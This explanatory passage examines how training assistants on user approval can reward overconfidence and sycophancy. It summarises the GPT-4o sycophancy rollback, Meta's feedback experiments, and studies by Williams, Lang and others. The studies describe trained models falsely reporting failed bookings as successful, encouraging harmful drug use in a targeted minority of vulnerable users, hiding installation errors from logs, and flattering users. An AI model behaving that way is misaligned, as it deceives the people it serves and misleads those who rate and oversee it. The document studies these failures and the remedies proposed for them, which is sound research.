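The model that bluffed about coding tasks never received the fees promised in its prompt, so bluffing had no effect on its later behaviour. But some providers of commercial assistants record how users react to an answer, such as whether they press a thumbs-up button, keep talking or come back the next day. When a provider uses these reactions to train later models or to choose between them, the reactions become *deployment feedback*, and the kinds of answers that users like become more common. If a model's payoff is whatever training reinforces, then the user's approval becomes the model's payoff as a sender.

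The garden shop's assistant had a bias of r/(2w), which depended on the shop's profits, and customers could not change it. With deployment feedback, the bias depends on what users approve of and how often they check the assistant's claims, so an assistant can learn to exaggerate even if its provider doesn't care what anybody buys.

### How approval rewards confidence

For illustration, suppose an assistant can either state an answer confidently or hedge it. Users check a share q of answers before rating them. A user who checks approves of a confident claim only if it is true. A user who doesn't check approves of a confident claim with probability 0.9, true or not. Hedged answers win approval with probability 0.6 from everyone. If the assistant's chance of being right is p, training for approval favours confidence when

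$$qp+0.9(1-q)>0.6,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{0.6-0.9(1-q)}{q}.$$

| Checking rate q | Chance of being right above which confidence pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 1/3 or less | 0 (confidence always pays) |

Once q falls to a third, the assistant sounds confident about everything, so users can't tell from its tone how certain it is. Its answers can still be informative, because a good model is usually right. If users check answers as rarely as they click on the sources in AI Overviews, about 1% of the time, q is far below a third.

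Even if every user checked the assistant's answers, it would answer confidently at 60% certainty, and the hydrangea's owner needs 75%. With full checking, the certainty threshold for a confident answer equals the approval rate for hedged answers, so users would have to approve of three in four hedged answers to raise the threshold to 75%. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" correspond to an approval rate of zero, which rewards guessing at any level of certainty.

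A provider can compensate for users who don't check by basing more of the training reward on a grader who knows the right answers. This has much the same effect as raising q.

### Why a better model can sound equally sure of everything

How often users check also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose acting on a false claim is ten times as bad for a user as having to check one. Checking is then worthwhile only when more than 10% of confident claims are false. If a model is confident about everything and right 80% of the time, users check its claims. If it is right 95% of the time, they don't, and training then favours confidence on every question. The model's answers stay reliable, but users can no longer distinguish the strong ones from the weak ones by its confidence.

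The weaker model does not settle into hedging on every hard question. Suppose that 75 of every 100 questions are easy for it, and that it gets 95% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones right, or 80% overall. While all users check its claims, training teaches it to hedge on the hard questions. Its confident claims are then 95% true, so users stop checking, and the next round of training removes the hedges. This cycle can repeat, or it can settle at a point where users check 55% of confident claims and the model is confident about 27% of the hard questions. At that point, exactly 90% of its confident claims are true, so users are indifferent about checking, and the model gets the same approval on hard questions whether or not it hedges.

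Now suppose 94 questions are easy for a stronger model, which gets 99% of them right but only 35% of the other six. It is right about 95% of the time even when it never hedges, so nobody checks its answers and nothing in training pushes it to hedge. Users who act on all 100 answers lose about 48, which is still less than the 100 they lose with the weaker model (1 per question, whether they check or not). They would lose only about 15 if the stronger model hedged on the six hard questions and they checked just those. But without hedges, users can't tell which six questions account for four fifths of its errors.

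These users know how accurate each model is. Users who overestimate a model's accuracy will stop checking too early.

### Targeting the users who are easiest to please

The first detailed experiments on this kind of training used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

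In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about an error, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about something harmful they badly wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported them, so the assistant learned to encourage them. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

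It is unlikely that everyone would reward encouragement of this kind, so the researchers repeated the drug-use and similar conversations with a mixed population in which most users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify and encourage them, while behaving properly with the other 98%. The conversations began with background about the user, which often described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model still targeted these users when the researchers left that description out.

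The approval formula suggests why a model would treat users differently. If half of all users check answers and the assistant can't tell which half, it gives everyone confident answers whenever its certainty is above 0.3. If it can tell, it gives confident answers to users who check only when its certainty is above 0.6, and to users who don't check at any level of certainty. Users who don't check then lose the protection they got from those who do. An assistant that remembers past conversations has some of the information it would need to tell the two groups apart.

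Williams and colleagues also tried two ways to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to change the model's behaviour but improved its scores on standard safety tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

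Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training, presumably because the tests contained few conversations like the ones those users had.

The results show that a small minority of users who reward harm can be enough to train a model to behave harmfully, and that an average over all users may hide what happens to that minority. They don't show how many real users would reward harm, because the researchers chose which simulated users would.

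### The GPT-4o rollback

User ratings helped shape an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the illustration above, this would correspond to giving less weight to the grader who knows the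 right answers.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The same update changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and the company thought each change might have contributed. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results looked good, as did the company's other evaluations, but none of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

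An A/B test based on ratings is a poor check on a model trained with ratings. If people approve of flattery, both the training and the test will favour it. The expert testers were a more independent source of evidence. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

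### Meta's tests on real users

Meta reports that users of its Meta AI chatbot attach a heart to about one in a thousand messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict which responses would get a heart, and used its predictions as part of the reward for training another. They weighted these predictions at 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in a second, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

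In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, users sent hearts 9.7% more often when the model was trained with the lower weight on hearts and 28% more often with the higher one. The responses also became more cheerful. But both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than a version trained without hearts, and the higher weight reduced helpfulness more. People often send a heart as they end a conversation, and a model trained too strongly on hearts began to repeat goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

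Across ten earlier models, the correlation between predicted and actual hearts was 0.95, so bad predictions don't explain these side effects. The reward accurately measured approval, which is different from helpfulness.

A later Meta project used feedback more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters for users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation, but concluded that these predictions were too easy to exploit to serve as a direct reward. For example, users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. An assistant trained on its predictions would learn to guess what the user meant instead of asking.

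Meta therefore relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences. It used predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate responses, from which it chose training examples.

Optimising too hard for a prediction can reduce the engagement it is supposed to increase. On conversations from real users, Meta's reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high share, but on internal conversations the figure was only 43.7%. When real users tried version 12, a measure of how deeply they engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to score well on the reward model rather than to satisfy people.

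Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement. These characters were for entertainment and companionship, so the increase is weak evidence of whether their claims were true.

### How much do people like agreement?

An approval-trained assistant becomes sycophantic only if users reward agreement. To see how strong that preference has to be, suppose the assistant can agree or disagree with a user whose opinion is right with probability p. Users who check approve if the assistant is right. Users who don't check approve of agreement more often than disagreement, by a margin Δ. Training then favours agreement when

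$$p>\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\Delta(1-q)}{2q}.$$

If all users check, the assistant agrees when the user is more likely to be right than wrong. If half of them check and Δ is 0.3, it agrees whenever the user has more than a 35% chance of being right. It always agrees once q, the share who check, falls below Δ/(1 + Δ). When Δ is 0.1, this happens if users check fewer than one answer in eleven. When checking is rare, a slight preference for agreement can therefore produce an assistant that never disagrees. A slight preference for disagreement would have an equally strong effect in the opposite direction, so the direction of people's preference matters more than its strength.

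In a related result about training on human preferences in general, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-rated answers. Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 possible answers agree with a user's mistake, and that four of these are among the ten with the highest ratings. Training the model to imitate those ten raises the share of sycophantic answers from 30% to 40%, even if the other 26 sycophantic answers had very low ratings.

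The best evidence that people reward agreement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often. In a set of online forum disputes where members had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models took the user's side 51% of the time.

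The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The preprint that Cheng and colleagues released in 2025 covered two of these experiments, with 1,604 participants.

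People who had chatted with the approving version considered themselves more in the right than people who had chatted with the disapproving one, by 25% on the rating scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the three experiments, participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and said they were more likely to return to it, by 13% in the live chats.

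These results suggest a positive Δ, but they compare approval with disapproval, with no neutral version. The researchers had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results also show only that participants said they would return, not that they did. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the less flattering chatbot, but they could lose part of a bonus by listening to flattery. Participants in the experiments on personal conflicts lost nothing by hearing that they were right.

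If people dislike criticism but already get about as much agreement as they want, training on approval would make a blunt assistant more agreeable, but only up to a moderate level. It may not always stop there. The updated GPT-4o looked good in its A/B test even though it was more sycophantic than the model it replaced.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A user who has no taste for flattery may still reward the wrong answers because some of the assistant's work is out of sight. In Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an evaluator sees part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest and rates the whole. Training on such ratings makes the work look as good as possible. On average,

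$$\text{apparent value}=\text{true value}+\text{overestimate}-\text{underestimate},$$

where the last two terms are the amounts by which the evaluator overrates some work and underrates other work.

Suppose the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best. Compared with the best behaviour, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so by the equation it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call a larger overestimate *deceptive inflation*, because the system gains by making its work look better than it is. They call a smaller underestimate *overjustification*, because the system gives up some real value to prove that it did well. Their proof assumes that the evaluator always sees the same thing when the same thing happens.

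In their example of deceptive inflation, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the user reads. Suppose a visible error is a loss of 1 to the user and a hidden one is a loss of 2, because the user won't know what to repair. If the log has no entry for the installation, the agent may have hidden a failure, or it may never have tried, which is no loss. If the user thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, the expected loss is 0.5. That is less than the loss from a visible error, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors. Training favours showing them only when the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 50%. In simulations with other values, the trained agent changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

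Users' suspicion can also distort training. Some software prints nothing when an installation succeeds, and a suspicious user may conclude that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to produce a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Assistants may learn to give long explanations for a similar reason, since Steyvers and colleagues found that length makes people more confident in an answer without helping them judge it.

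The problem would disappear if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves. If the agent always tries the installation and always hides its errors, the evaluator would infer from a silent log that the installation failed and rate it accordingly. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic. A more modest remedy is a training method that accounts for what the evaluator couldn't see. In four small tests, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. The corrected method found it in three, though the researchers thought one of those successes was luck. But the correction requires knowing what the evaluator believes, which differs from person to person.

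### Ratings after the outcome

Another remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the user knows how things turned out. Real outcomes can take months, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *RLHS*. Their shopping assistant could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. A second language model played the customer, who chose a product or bought nothing. The customer rated the assistant immediately in one version of the training, and in the other only after learning whether the product had the required feature.

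The researchers scored each purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. When the customer rated the assistant immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the average purchase score fell below zero. When the customer rated it after seeing the outcome, both rose and the score ended above zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer had. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two had it, while the one trained on later ratings said that none did.

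The later ratings also made the model more truthful on general tests such as TruthfulQA, although all its extra training was about shopping. In a study with human participants, customers who used the assistant trained this way made better purchases and were more satisfied.

In the approval formula, a rating given after the outcome has the same effect as raising q, but users don't have to check anything. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate.

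An inaccurate simulation can still leave an assistant's honest mistakes uncorrected. The simulator in the shopping experiment could look up each product's features, but a model simulating the summer after the hydrangea's owner pruned it would have to know which kind of hydrangea it was. If the model shared the assistant's mistaken belief that the plant flowers on new growth, the simulated plant would flower and the assistant would get a good rating.

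Providers can also wait to see what users actually do, such as whether they come back. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slingshot AI did this with Ash, its mental-health chatbot. The researchers trained a model to predict 39 aspects of users' later behaviour, including whether they would express an insight, complain or return within a few days. They then used different combinations of these predictions to choose between possible replies, and tested the results on simulated users.

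Rewarding only the predictions about returning raised the expected return rate by 0.8 percentage points, while rewarding a combination of 26 signals raised it by 1.5 points. Rewarding only signs that the user agreed with the chatbot achieved 95% of the 1.5-point gain. An assistant can win such agreement by repeating what the user already thinks, and the researchers treat this result as a form of sycophancy. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were disclosing less, not that they felt better.

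The company chose the combination of 26 signals for a live test, partly because it avoided these side effects. The test ran for three weeks with about 6,700 people in each group. The share of users who returned after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new model than with the previous one. The new model's users also expressed more insights and more positive feelings. The test did not measure whether their symptoms improved, because too few users complete the necessary questionnaires.

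A user's return comes later than a thumbs up, but it is still a reaction to the conversation unless the user has since learned whether the advice was good. Someone who asked about a hydrangea might return within a week to ask about tulips, months before the hydrangea is due to flower.
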